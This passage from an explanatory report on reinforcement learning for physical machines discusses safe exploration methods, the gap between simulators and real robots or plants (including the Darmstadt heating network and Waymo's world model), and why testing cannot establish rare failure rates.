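An algorithm can also exceed its limit at the end of training. Daneshmand and colleagues gave a constrained algorithm called CPO a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. It met the limit on an easy simulated robot, but on the Go1 it ended at 0.96 falls per episode. Over the whole run, the Go1 fell more than twice as often with CPO as with PPO, which had no limit.

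### A second policy that takes over near danger

Designers can have a second controller step in before a fall instead of penalizing the learner afterwards. *Recovery RL* (2020) uses a task policy that pursues only the reward and a recovery policy that steers away from danger. Before the task policy starts to learn, the method uses recorded data to identify where safety violations are likely. In physical experiments, it balanced successes against violations about three times as well as earlier methods.

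Google researchers adapted the idea to a real four-legged robot. The procedure of Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, has five steps:

1. The designers define a trigger set of states in which the robot is close to falling but can still recover, for example because its body is too low or too tilted.
2. Outside this set, the learner policy acts and explores.
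3. When the robot enters the set, the recovery policy takes over and tries to stabilise it.
4. A simplified model predicts what the robot would do over the next few steps under the learner. The learner gets control back only if the predicted path stays out of the trigger set, which prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth.
5. The learner loses a point of reward for every step on which the recovery policy acts, so it learns to need less help.

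The recovery policy must take over before the robot reaches a state it can't recover from. The team first calculated which foot positions the robot could recover from, then adjusted the trigger set on the real robot while a random policy controlled it.

In *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, Yang (2022) reports that the robot learned an energy-saving gait and a narrow "catwalk" without falling, but fell four times while learning to balance on two diagonal legs. Training on the hardware took 115 minutes in total. Use of the recovery policy dropped from 20 percent to almost nothing for the energy-saving gait, but only from 82.5 to 67.5 percent for two-legged balancing, where the learner still depended heavily on it.

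Two design features made exploration gentler. The learner chose only the rhythm and placement of the steps, and a model predictive controller calculated the motor torques, so a random choice produced an odd step rather than a jolt to a motor. The two-legged policy was also trained in simulation first.

### Failures that need a person

Robot arms can push an object out of reach or break it. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) call these events "intervention-requiring failures" in *Failure-Aware RL*, because a person has to retrieve or replace the object before learning can continue. They tried to prevent such failures while a real Franka arm improved skills it had already learned from demonstrations.

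The arm had three tasks: pushing a supposedly fragile object around a wall, pushing an object past a decorative flower that a person kept moving, and kicking a ball towards a target on uneven turf. For each task, a person operated the arm by remote control for 30 to 60 minutes and recorded successes, escapes from near-failures, and failures. The researchers used these examples to train a task policy, a recovery policy and a model that predicts failures a few steps ahead. Only the task policy continued to learn after that, and the recovery policy replaced any action whose predicted risk was too high.

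Over 50 episodes per task, the arm had 73.1 percent fewer failures on average with protection than with the same kind of learning without it. Each step the arm spent in failure counted as one failure, so a single long failure could count many times. The percentage therefore doesn't show how often a person had to intervene.

Li and colleagues also report that performance rose by 11.3 percent. Their scores show that this is the protected arm's average improvement over its own starting level. The unprotected arm improved by about 15 percent from lower starting scores, and it finished slightly ahead in one task and behind in two. The scores varied so much between episodes that these differences mean little. Protection did not clearly improve the arm's learning, but it doesn't seem to have hurt it much either.

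In simulated versions of such tasks, with much longer training, the protected learner still failed in 879 to 3,393 episodes per million steps. At the real arm's speed of about five actions a second, that would be one failure every one to four minutes. A person working beside the arm might tolerate this rate if each failure meant picking up a puck, but not if it meant a broken vase.

### Starting from a policy that is already safe

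Wendl and colleagues begin with a cautious policy, called a prior, that keeps to the cost budget but performs poorly. A new policy then learns to do better. Before each action, the method adds the cost already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the new policy takes the action and the prior then finishes the episode. The new policy may act only if the total is below the budget, d; otherwise, the prior takes over. Suppose the budget is 10, the car has used 4, and discounting is negligible. The new policy acts if the estimate is 5, but the prior takes over if it is 7.

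The estimate comes from several neural networks that predict what the machine will do next. The method assumes a higher cost where their predictions disagree, so the learner gets more freedom as data accumulate and the networks agree more often. The learner practices riskier actions inside this learned model, where a simulated episode ends as soon as the prior would have taken over. The method then credits the learner with a low estimate of the reward the prior would still have earned, which encourages it to look for better routes that need no takeover.

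Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that the prior stays within the budget under every model of the machine considered plausible at the start, and that the real machine is one of them. In the two-world example, this would mean that the designers already know one safe action. The guarantee also covers only expected cost, so it would not rule out the robot that starts a fire once in 10,000 episodes.

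The researchers tested the method on a real remote-controlled race car that acts 60 times a second and must reach a goal behind three tyres. The safety penalty was the car's kinetic energy when it hit a tyre, plus an added penalty for leaving the area. In five separate training runs, the car ended with about twice the prior's reward, and its average penalty stayed within the limit throughout. The test is good evidence that a fast machine can improve without exceeding an agreed amount of damage. It doesn't show that the car never crashed, because a light touch on a tyre adds little to the penalty and the researchers report average penalties, not the number of collisions.

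*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar result from three runs on a real race car. Its method requires a policy to meet the budget under each of several plausible models of the car. When the researchers used only the average estimate, the car incurred higher costs during training. They acknowledge that their method effectively requires people to reset the machine between episodes, which is hard to arrange in practice.

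### When the rescuer is unreliable

A recovery policy makes learning harder. Suppose the learner proposes to lean further forward, the recovery policy steps back instead, and the robot stays up. If the training data pair the learner's proposal with this result, leaning forward appears to have kept the robot up. Daneshmand and colleagues' method, SafeExplorer, avoids this by adjusting the learner's choices only on steps where the learner was in control. It also trains the learner to imitate the recovery policy, but only in successful rescues.

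The tests used three simulated robots and compared the method with PPO, which had no recovery policy. The recovery policies had to be trained first, and the robots fell many times during that training, so the benefit depends on whether those falls are counted.

| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction if the recovery policy's own training counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
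| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21-fold |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Unitree Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

The smaller reductions apply to a team that must train a recovery policy from scratch and uses it only once. A team that already has a good stabilising controller, or reuses one for many tasks, gets closer to the larger reductions. If the Go1 acted fifty times a second, 830 falls in 16 million steps would mean about one fall every six and a half minutes. Daneshmand and colleagues do not claim that the method is practical on hardware, partly because it still needs millions of steps.

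The results depend heavily on the quality of the recovery policy. On the Ant, 8.7 percent of rescues ended in a fall, and SafeExplorer was the only method in the main comparison that learned the task to the required standard. With an even worse recovery policy on another simulated robot, the learner fell about three times as often as PPO and didn't learn the task. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a recovery policy succeeds before relying on it.

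### Ways to explore less

A learner that uses only logged data causes no new failures during training. However, Daneshmand and colleagues note that collecting the data may have involved failures, and that the range of situations in the data limits how good the policy can be. These methods usually penalise actions that the data cover poorly, so the policy stays close to what earlier controllers did. Learning from logs therefore suits a plant with years of records better than a new robot. Logs of careful operation may also contain few failures to learn from, which is why Li and colleagues had a person deliberately steer the arm into failures.

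Logged data can also provide a starting point for learning on the machine. In a second experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained the race car's prior on 25,000 recorded steps, by their estimate roughly ten minutes of driving. The car then improved further on the track while its average cost stayed within the budget. Another policy, trained in a simulator, had driven the car to collect those records, so the experiment still relied indirectly on a simulator.

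Starting from a demonstrated policy avoids most of the initial flailing, because the arm can already push roughly the right way. However, the policy initially covers only the situations and habits that the demonstrator showed. Later exploration can still cause failures, and the wrong learning method can destroy the skill. When Li and colleagues used three standard constrained algorithms to improve a demonstrated policy in simulation, all three ended with far lower scores than the team's own method.

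A human ready to intervene can handle situations that no designer anticipated, but supervising the robot requires much of the labour that automatic learning was meant to save. The person also has to react in time. This is often possible with a slow robot arm but rarely with a falling robot, so people working with legged robots mostly help after the fall.

### What a machine can now learn on the job

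A small, sturdy robot can learn to walk from scratch in about an hour, with a person nearby to untangle and repair it. With a good recovery policy or a safe prior, a four-legged robot can refine its gait, an arm can improve its pushing, and a model race car can double its reward. These experiments all took place in controlled settings, where the likely problems were a worn foot, a dented tyre or a ball out of reach.

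Much less is known about the remaining rate of failure. Google's robot fell four times in 115 minutes, or about twice an hour, but all four falls happened in the hardest of the three tasks. The studies of the arm and the race car give no comparable count. Two falls an hour is acceptable for a light robot in a laboratory, but at that rate a car driven for an hour a day would have two serious failures a day. Developers of cars and other heavy machines therefore use trial and error in simulators, where the number of failures hardly matters, though the simulator must be accurate.

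## The gap between the simulator and the world

A policy trained in simulation can work well on a real machine even if the simulator is inexact. The simulator only has to be accurate about whatever affects the policy's success, but designers can't always tell in advance what that will be.

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a policy performs in its simulator and how it performs on the real plant. With J for the expected return, as before, the gap is

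|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|.

In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish the differences between a simulator and the world from the drop in performance when a policy moves from one to the other. The wrong wallpaper in a simulator does no harm to a policy that reads only joint angles, but a 20-millisecond error in the motor delay may make the robot fall. They conclude that an exact simulator is impractical, and that it is unnecessary if the policy tolerates the remaining differences.

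### Where the differences come from

Contact between objects is one of the hardest things to simulate. Real materials deform under pressure, and their friction changes with sliding speed. Many simulators instead assume that objects touch at single points and use a simplified friction model, because this is quick to compute. So a gripper that holds a cup firmly in the simulator may let it slip in reality.

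Most simulators also assume that a motor delivers the commanded torque instantly. Real motors lag, their gears have play, and the manufacturer's software may filter commands in ways that outsiders can't inspect. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) names motor behaviour and communication delays as the main reasons why walking policies fail to transfer. As a robot's battery voltage drops, so does its maximum torque (U in the earlier example of an unstable plant), and the robot can't recover from some leans that it could recover from in training.

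Simulated sensor noise is often independent from one reading to the next, so a policy can average it out. Real sensor errors depend on heat, light and motion, and they tend to persist, so averaging does little to correct the readings from, for example, a camera facing the sun.

Parts also wear, so the gap can grow after engineers install and test the policy. Lademann and colleagues point out that electricity tariffs change and owners of industrial plants add components, and that each change may require a revised simulator and a retrained policy.

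People are even harder to model. Simulated pedestrians usually follow set paths or react in simple ways, and a policy may come to depend on them always stepping back. Safety measures can also widen the gap. Engineers often give a real robot virtual walls that keep it in its work area but leave them out of the simulator, so the policy is trained without ever being stopped by one.

### Errors that average out and errors that training finds

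Suppose 1,000 possible gaits would all move a robot at exactly 1 metre per second. The simulator's estimate of each gait's speed is off by a random amount, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, so its estimates are almost exactly right on average. But the gait that looks fastest will appear to reach about 1.32 metres per second, because it has the largest error in its favour. With a million gaits, the fastest would appear to reach about 1.49, because a more thorough search during training selects more strongly for the simulator's errors.

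Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* that a model can be 99 percent accurate on average and still be wrong about one crucial transition, which a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. Researchers call this simulator exploitation. The paper proposes training the simulator against an opponent that looks for the policy whose simulated and real returns differ most.

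*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes how engineers tested steering networks on recorded video, shifting each image to show roughly what the camera would have seen from another position in the lane. The shift treated the world as flat, so anything above the road surface looked distorted. The engineers became suspicious when networks that had learned only to keep to a lane made perfect lane changes. The networks were steering along whatever path kept the distortions small. Such a network could score well in the test but drive poorly on a real road, which doesn't have these distortions.

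The driver-assistance company comma.ai ran into the same shortcut. In its simulator, the image got worse the further the car strayed from the recorded path, so the driving network could use the flaws to tell which way to steer. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) explains that the company added noise to the network that processes the images, limiting its output to roughly 700 bits of information and leaving less room for faint clues. Both companies' networks learned from human driving rather than from a reward, so the problem is not limited to reinforcement learning.

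In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained neural networks to predict the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from 200 seconds of walking data that contained no falls. Singh then used reinforcement learning to train policies inside these networks, where at most 0.2 percent of episodes ended in a fall. When Singh ran the same policies in a conventional physics simulator, the robot fell in all 80 episodes. The policies had moved into states and commands about seven times as far from the recorded data as those of a policy that could walk. Even that far from the data, the networks still predicted that the robot would stay up. Singh had no real robot, so the experiment measures the gap between two simulators, but the mechanism would be the same on a real robot.

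### How much can a one percent error cost?

A result called the simulation lemma limits the damage from a wrong model. It measures the model's error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the world give to any event. If that difference is at most ε for every transition, and each reward lies between 0 and R, then for any policy

|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ γεR / (1 − γ)²,

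where γ is the discount factor. A wrong transition can cost at most everything the policy might still earn, R/(1 − γ). It happens with probability at most ε at each step and affects rewards from the next step on, which brings in the factor γ. Adding up the discounted steps at which it could happen contributes the other 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, the limit is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99. The highest possible return is 100, so the limit guarantees almost nothing for a model that is wrong by one percent per step.

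The classic formula exaggerates, however. It adds a fresh one percent of error at every step, and eventually counts more than 100 percent of the probability as misplaced. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead tracked how much the model and the world still agree. At least 99 percent of the agreement survives each step, so about 37 percent is left after 100 steps. The exact worst case is then

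R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) ≈ 49.7.

A walking robot with a trap state, meaning a state it can never leave, can reach this limit. In the simulator it walks forever and earns 1 per step, for a discounted return of 100. In the world it has a one percent chance per step of falling and never getting up, which lowers its expected discounted return to about 50.3.

The lemma compares the same policy in two settings. A designer also wants to know how much worse the policy that did best in the simulator might perform on the real machine than the best policy for that machine. Lobel and Parr's argument limits that loss to twice the figure above, or about 99.5 out of 100, so the guarantee is again nearly useless.

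Results in practice are often much better, largely because most errors do not lead to traps. If the robot in the example lost one step's reward and then got up, the difference would shrink from about 50 to about 1. Real robots recover like this all the time, because each new measurement lets the policy correct the last misplaced step.

Total variation also ignores distance. If a simulator predicts that a foot will land at exactly one spot and the foot lands a millimetre away, the total variation is 1, the same as if it had gone through the floor. Dann and colleagues recommend measures that account for the distance between outcomes. The lemma also assumes that the error could be present in every state, while a trained policy visits only some of them. Aljalbout and colleagues cite results in which models that were accurate mainly around high-return behaviour produced better controllers than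 uniformly accurate models.

### Training on many simulators at once

Domain randomisation, which Figure AI used for its humanoids, accepts that the simulator will be wrong and trains the policy on many versions of it. Training looks for

max_π E_ξ[ J(π, ξ) ],

where ξ stands for one set of physical properties, such as the robot's mass, the motor delay and the friction of the floor. The designers choose the range of each property and how likely its values are.

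The E in this formula is an average, so a policy can score well overall and still fail badly in rare conditions. Suppose a fast gait earns 10 points on a dry floor but −20 on ice, where it always ends in a fall, and a careful gait earns 8 on both. If 5 percent of the simulated floors are icy, the fast gait averages 8.5 and beats the careful one. If 10 percent are icy, it averages only 7. Whether the robot falls on ice therefore depends on the percentage of icy floors its developers chose for the simulator. A policy can avoid this tradeoff if it can infer the type of floor from its first few steps, and some methods train an additional network to do this.

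Varying a simulator's parameters cannot make up for a physical effect that the simulator leaves out. Bloor and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a model's parameters from uncertainty about whether its form is right. Randomising friction creates thousands of different floors, but if the simulator models every floor as rigid, none of them will behave like a loose rug that bunches up under a robot's foot.

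Engineers can also correct the simulator with data from the real machine, if they have the right data. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with Digit, a humanoid robot made by Agility Robotics. The robot fell whenever it had to walk backwards, so the researchers had no valid recordings of backward walking, the movement they most needed to fix. Their method found no simulator settings that reproduced the fall, and the policies they then refined in the adjusted simulator failed in the same way.

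### Policies that transfer well

Walking robots are nevertheless strong evidence that training in simulation can work. Figure AI trained a policy entirely in simulation and ran it unchanged on ten humanoids, though the fast torque loop beneath the policy helps by compensating for errors in how the simulator models the motors. The company acknowledges that training guarantees success only on the simulated robots, and it does not say how many times the real ones fell. Aljalbout and colleagues list other successes, including four-legged robots on rough ground and racing drones that beat human champions.

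Lupu and colleagues transferred policies from simulation to their small four-legged ant robot without domain randomisation. They trained 2,304 policies in simulation, picked ten with simulated speeds from 13 to 23 centimetres per second, and ran each on the real robot for ten minutes. All ten walked in the right direction, but their ranking changed, and the best policy in simulation came sixth on the real robot.

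A mismatch between simulated and real-world scores hardly matters for a robot that only has to walk, but it matters more to a developer who uses simulated scores to decide which policy to install or to estimate how often a car will crash. Researchers can check for this by running several policies in both settings and calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the correlation is near 1, improvements in simulation are likely to carry over, but if it is near 0, the simulated scores are of little help in choosing between policies, even if all the policies work.

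### The heating network in Darmstadt

The result was less encouraging in 2026 for the heating network at the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt, even though the plant responds slowly and its developers had carefully calibrated the simulator. The network supplies hot water at 70°C when the factory is producing and 55°C when it is only heating the building. The learned policy chose settings every 180 seconds. The older rule-based controller took over whenever the temperature in the middle of the buffer tank left its permitted range, which was 45 to 85°C during production and 40 to 85°C when only the building was being heated.

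The developers checked the simulator against two days of measurements. Its totals were off by 6 percent for electricity and 5 percent for gas. Several calibrated values were at the limits of their permitted ranges, which suggests either a fault in the model or errors in the measurements.

They then compared the policy with the rule-based controller over 90 simulated days and over three days on the real plant. Lower is better for cost, temperature shortfall and emissions, and higher is better for the rest.

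| | Simulation: rules | Simulation: learned | Plant: rules | Plant: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall from target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average run of heat and power units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
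| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the policy cut costs by 18 percent and kept the water slightly closer to its target temperature than the rule-based controller did. On the plant, it cost about 4 percent more than the rule-based controller, and its temperature shortfall was more than three times as large. Its daily reward loss rose from about 15 points in simulation to 99 on the plant, while the rule-based controller's rose from 20 to 32.

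The difference in cost is weak evidence. The trial lasted only three days, and the researchers couldn't start both controllers from the same tank temperatures. A controller that starts with a hot tank needs less heating, which could matter when the costs differ by only 0.3 cents. The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss, because the policy did 2.4 K worse than the rules after doing slightly better in simulation.

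The two halves of the table also cover different periods, so comparing them does not isolate the simulator's error. A cleaner test would rerun the same three days in the simulator, starting from the tank temperatures measured on the plant. Outsiders may be able to try this, since Lademann, Clement and colleagues (2026) published scenario data and results for the network in *Supplementary Material*.

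A simulator can have small errors in its energy totals but large errors in the tank's temperature, because over two days too much heat in one hour can cancel too little in another. Users still need the tank to be warm enough at seven in the morning, whatever the total. The policy also kept switching the storage tank between charging and discharging, and checking total energy barely tests how well the simulator handles that. Either effect could explain part of the shortfall, though the experiment did not test them separately.

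The result was cooler water and a slightly higher bill. The argument's third premise, that training conditions differ from the world, was true here, but the difference caused no harm. The same loss of performance in a car's braking would be far more serious.

### The right physics with the wrong reward

A policy can perform identically in the simulator and on the plant and still disappoint its owner if the reward does not express what the owner wants. Making the simulator's physics more accurate cannot close this second gap, which is between the reward and its intended purpose.

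The Darmstadt reward was a weighted sum of the cost of electricity, gas and maintenance and penalties for missing the target temperature, switching units on, running them too briefly and ending an episode early. Setting the weights meant deciding how many euros a degree was worth. Suppose that letting the tank run three degrees cool saves two euros a day. The policy will let it cool if the penalty is 50 cents per degree per day, but not if it is one euro. The researchers used the old controller as a reference for the weights, which gave them realistic values but not necessarily ones that matched the operators' preferences.

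In simulation, the policy earned a much better total reward than the rules, but it cut the average run of the heat and power units from 15.6 hours to 4.4. Shorter runs mean more starts and stops, which wear the machines out. The designers penalised each start and enforced a minimum run of three hours, but at the weights they chose, the other gains were worth more than the penalties. An operator who has to pay for overhauls might set the start penalty higher.

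The constant switching of the storage tank is harder to interpret. It steadied temperatures by making the network respond as though it held more hot water. However, the owners had hoped that the policy would store heat so that the units could generate electricity when prices were favourable. Lademann and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the discount factor, the lack of forecasts, and a reward whose weights and delays did too little to favour planning ahead, so a badly chosen reward is only part of the explanation. The behaviour also appeared in the simulator, so an error in its physics is unlikely to be the main cause.

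A protective penalty can itself distort behaviour. One of Singh's learned simulators contained five predictors, and Singh deducted reward wherever they disagreed, to keep the policy away from poorly understood states. The deductions outweighed any reward the policy could earn by walking, so it learned to end each episode immediately, and the average episode shrank from 228 steps to one.

### When someone interferes with the sensors

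Domain randomisation treats sensor errors as bad luck. A person who deliberately blinds a camera or falsifies a reading can choose the error that does most harm. The relevant test is then the worst case,

max_π min_δ J(π, δ),

where δ is any interference within some assumed limit.

Small sensor errors can matter much more when they all go in the same direction than when they are random. Suppose a thermometer has random errors of about one degree. The average of 100 readings will usually be within a fifth of a degree of the true temperature. But if somebody makes every reading one degree too low, averaging removes none of that error, and a controller that relies on the thermometer will keep a tank one degree too hot.

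Aljalbout and colleagues describe adversarial training, in which a policy trains against a second learner that is rewarded for disrupting it. This makes the policy more robust, but only against the kinds and amounts of interference that the designers allow. If they set the limit too high, the policy becomes too cautious to be of much use. If the opponent controls every sensor reading, the readings carry no information and no amount of training helps. Engineers therefore also install sensors that work on different principles, so that it is hard to fool them all in the same way. The machine still needs a safe action to take when the sensors disagree.

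### Learned world models and who can check them

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what a machine's sensors will register after each action. Engineers train it on recordings instead of writing out the physics. In February 2026, Waymo presented one built on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo's model generates camera images and lidar data, which are distance measurements made with lasers. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or other traffic, and can turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed.

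This addresses the main weakness of domain randomisation, because nobody has to devise an equation for an event such as furniture floating down a flooded street. Waymo showed that scene, along with a tornado and an elephant. Its cars could not encounter any of these often enough to learn from them. But a convincing scene can still misrepresent things that matter to the car, such as how deep the water is or how the brakes behave in it. Quality is also harder to keep stable in long simulations, and Waymo developed a more efficient version of its simulator to extend them.

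Cars may also mishandle real floods even when a simulator can generate them. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road in Texas. According to recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), the cars "may slow but not stop" on faster roads when they detect such water. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that flooded streets stopped several cars in November. Neither event proves that the world model was at fault, because the cars could have detected the water correctly and then followed a poor rule for responding to it.

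Policies trained in a learned world model can work on real roads. Goff and colleagues trained one to steer and released it to comma.ai's users. Over about two months and 40,026 trips, it was engaged for 52 percent of the distance. This is evidence that the product is useful, but it doesn't show that it is safe, because a human driver was supervising, a conventional controller handled the speed, and the study did not count errors.

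Prediction accuracy can be a misleading way to judge a world model. Singh adjusted 18 copies of a published world model of the ANYmal robot with data from the physics simulator used for testing. All 18 predicted that simulator's behaviour better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead. Yet policies trained in 13 of them, including the three most accurate, failed to walk properly, while those trained in the original walked.

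A different check worked much better. Singh took a policy already known to walk, ran it in each model, and measured how well it still followed its commands. The resulting ranking of the original and the 18 copies was close to the ranking of the policies trained in them, with a rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But all the models came from a single original, so the check may only have measured how much each differed from it. The check also requires a policy that people already trust, which the developers of a new machine may not have.

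Singh did this work alone on a 2017 laptop, because the model's developers had released their code, a recording and a trained network. Waymo's announcement includes examples of simulated scenes but no figures for how closely the Driver's behaviour in them matches its behaviour on the road. The company has the data to produce such figures, since its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles on their own by February. It could rerun recorded trips inside the model and count how often the simulated car brakes, yields or stops where the real one did. A regulator or independent researcher would need access to both the model and the driving records to do the same.

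## Why testing cannot establish rare failure rates before deployment

Running a finished policy on the real machine and counting its failures works badly when failures are rare, because a machine could be unacceptably dangerous and still get through any practical test without one. This is the fourth premise of the argument, and it follows from simple arithmetic. Real-machine testing does avoid relying on a simulator, whose errors may be hard to rule out, and it works well for frequent failures, such as those of a laboratory robot that falls every day.

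### What a clean record proves

Let p be the unknown probability that a policy causes a serious failure in one trial, where a trial might be a mile of driving or an hour of operation. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester can then work out how large p could be before a clean record would be surprising, meaning that it had only a 5 percent chance of happening:

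(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. Any machine with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of getting through all 1,000 trials without failing. The probability that this machine is safe also depends on how plausible its safety was before the test, so it is not necessarily 95 percent.

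ISO 21448, the car industry's standard for hazards that arise without any component breaking, uses the same formula. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how the formula sets the distance a test vehicle must cover. The paper adds that the vehicle fails if a hazardous event occurs. Testers cannot keep driving until the numbers improve, because extra chances to pass would make it more likely that a dangerous vehicle is approved.

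The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that test conditions match those of later use, and that the system doesn't change. If the second assumption is false, even a perfect test record doesn't show that the system is safe. For example, a driving policy that never failed on dry roads but caused a death every 5 million miles in snow could drive a billion miles in Phoenix without killing anyone. In a city where a tenth of driving is in snow, the same policy would cause two deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the rate of human drivers in the United States.

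### Hundreds of millions of miles

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) calculates how much test driving it would take to show that driverless cars are no deadlier than human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by the 2013 death rate per mile). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

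Even a good car would probably fail this test. A car exactly as safe as the human average would cause three deaths over that distance on average, so it would pass only one time in twenty. A car twice as safe would pass about 22 percent of the time, and one ten times as safe about 74 percent. Once failures occur, the developer has to estimate a rate instead of relying on a clean record, and the distances grow. Kalra and Paddock give these figures, in miles:

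| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent better than that of human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives a car that really is 20 percent better an 80 percent chance of proving it.

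Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, objected in an online discussion that the fleet of 100 cars makes the problem look absurd. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years and, by the same arithmetic, 275 million in about five months. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how someone could justify letting a vehicle operate on a large scale, and a fleet of 100,000 cars already does. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles on their own, but they drove most of them while carrying the public.

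### A billion hours without a failure

The problem is older than driverless cars and does not depend on machine learning. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered flight software that must have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this limit would fail on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

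Butler and Finelli also examined whether testers could fix faults as they appeared and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from an experiment in which programmers removed faults from a program one at a time. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

They allowed one exception, for systems that make few decisions and can be tested much faster than they run. If a system acts once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A heating policy that acts every three minutes comes closer to this exception than a car, but only in a simulator, because nobody can speed up a real hot-water tank. If the owner of a single plant would tolerate one serious failure every ten years, then by the 3/n rule the plant must run for 30 years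 without one. A three-day trial like the one in Darmstadt can at best show that serious failures happen less than once a day. A slow, one-off plant can thus be harder to test on the hardware than a car, because testers can combine the miles driven by a thousand cars. The plant's owner has to rely on the likely failures being mild and on the older controller that can take over.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking how much a test should change someone's existing confidence in a system. Their example was a commercial aircraft with a target of 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour. Strigini later summarised that the flying done before certification added almost nothing to the confidence people already had.

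A simple case shows why. If every failure rate seems equally plausible before the test, then after n clean hours the probability of getting through another m hours is

n / (n + m).

After a thousand hours without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another thousand without one, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running a billion.

### What a learned policy makes worse

The arithmetic is the same for a learned policy as for a hand-written program, but engineers have never relied on it alone. They also use evidence about how a program is built, and there is less of that evidence for a learned policy.

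Strictly speaking, test results for one version of a program do not apply to an updated version. But an engineer who rewrites a braking routine can list the other parts of the program that use it and argue that the rest will behave as before. Retraining can change all of a neural network's weights at once, so a policy that has improved at roundabouts may have become worse at zebra crossings. Developers rerun their old tests to catch this, but those tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include.

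Testers can also read ordinary code to see which inputs the program treats alike. If it applies one rule below 30 miles per hour and another above, a few tests on each side of the boundary can reveal a lot. A network has no such rule to read, and it may treat two scenes differently even if they look the same to a person. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that such systems can fail in routine driving as well as in rare emergencies. They cite a finding that over 90 percent of crashes involving autonomous vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Most driving is routine, so most crashes would probably happen in routine conditions whether a person or a machine was driving, but the figure is still a good reason to spend some of the test budget on routine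 driving.

Conditions also drift after the test, as roads change, sensors age and pedestrians get used to the cars. This affects conventional controllers too, but an engineer can often use a formula to predict how one will respond to a weaker motor.

Large conventional programs, like learned controllers, are too complicated for anyone to understand completely, and Butler and Finelli were writing about such programs. The difference, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, is that machine learning rules out most of the established ways to gain confidence in a design. Confidence therefore depends more on testing in operation, which is the evidence that takes longest to collect.

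### Starting from what engineers already know

New human drivers can get a licence after a test of less than an hour, without first driving 275 million failure-free miles. Such a short test is useful only because most people who passed similar tests went on to drive acceptably. Developers of driverless cars can reasonably ask to use knowledge from past experience as well.

The standard way to combine it with test results is Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states how plausible each failure rate is before the test and then updates those probabilities. When the test produces very few failures, the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and few assessors could defend a complete set of them. Zhao and colleagues therefore use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only what they can defend, for example a confidence θ that the car already meets an ambitious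 target rate ε. The calculation then uses the least favourable set of starting probabilities that fits this statement.

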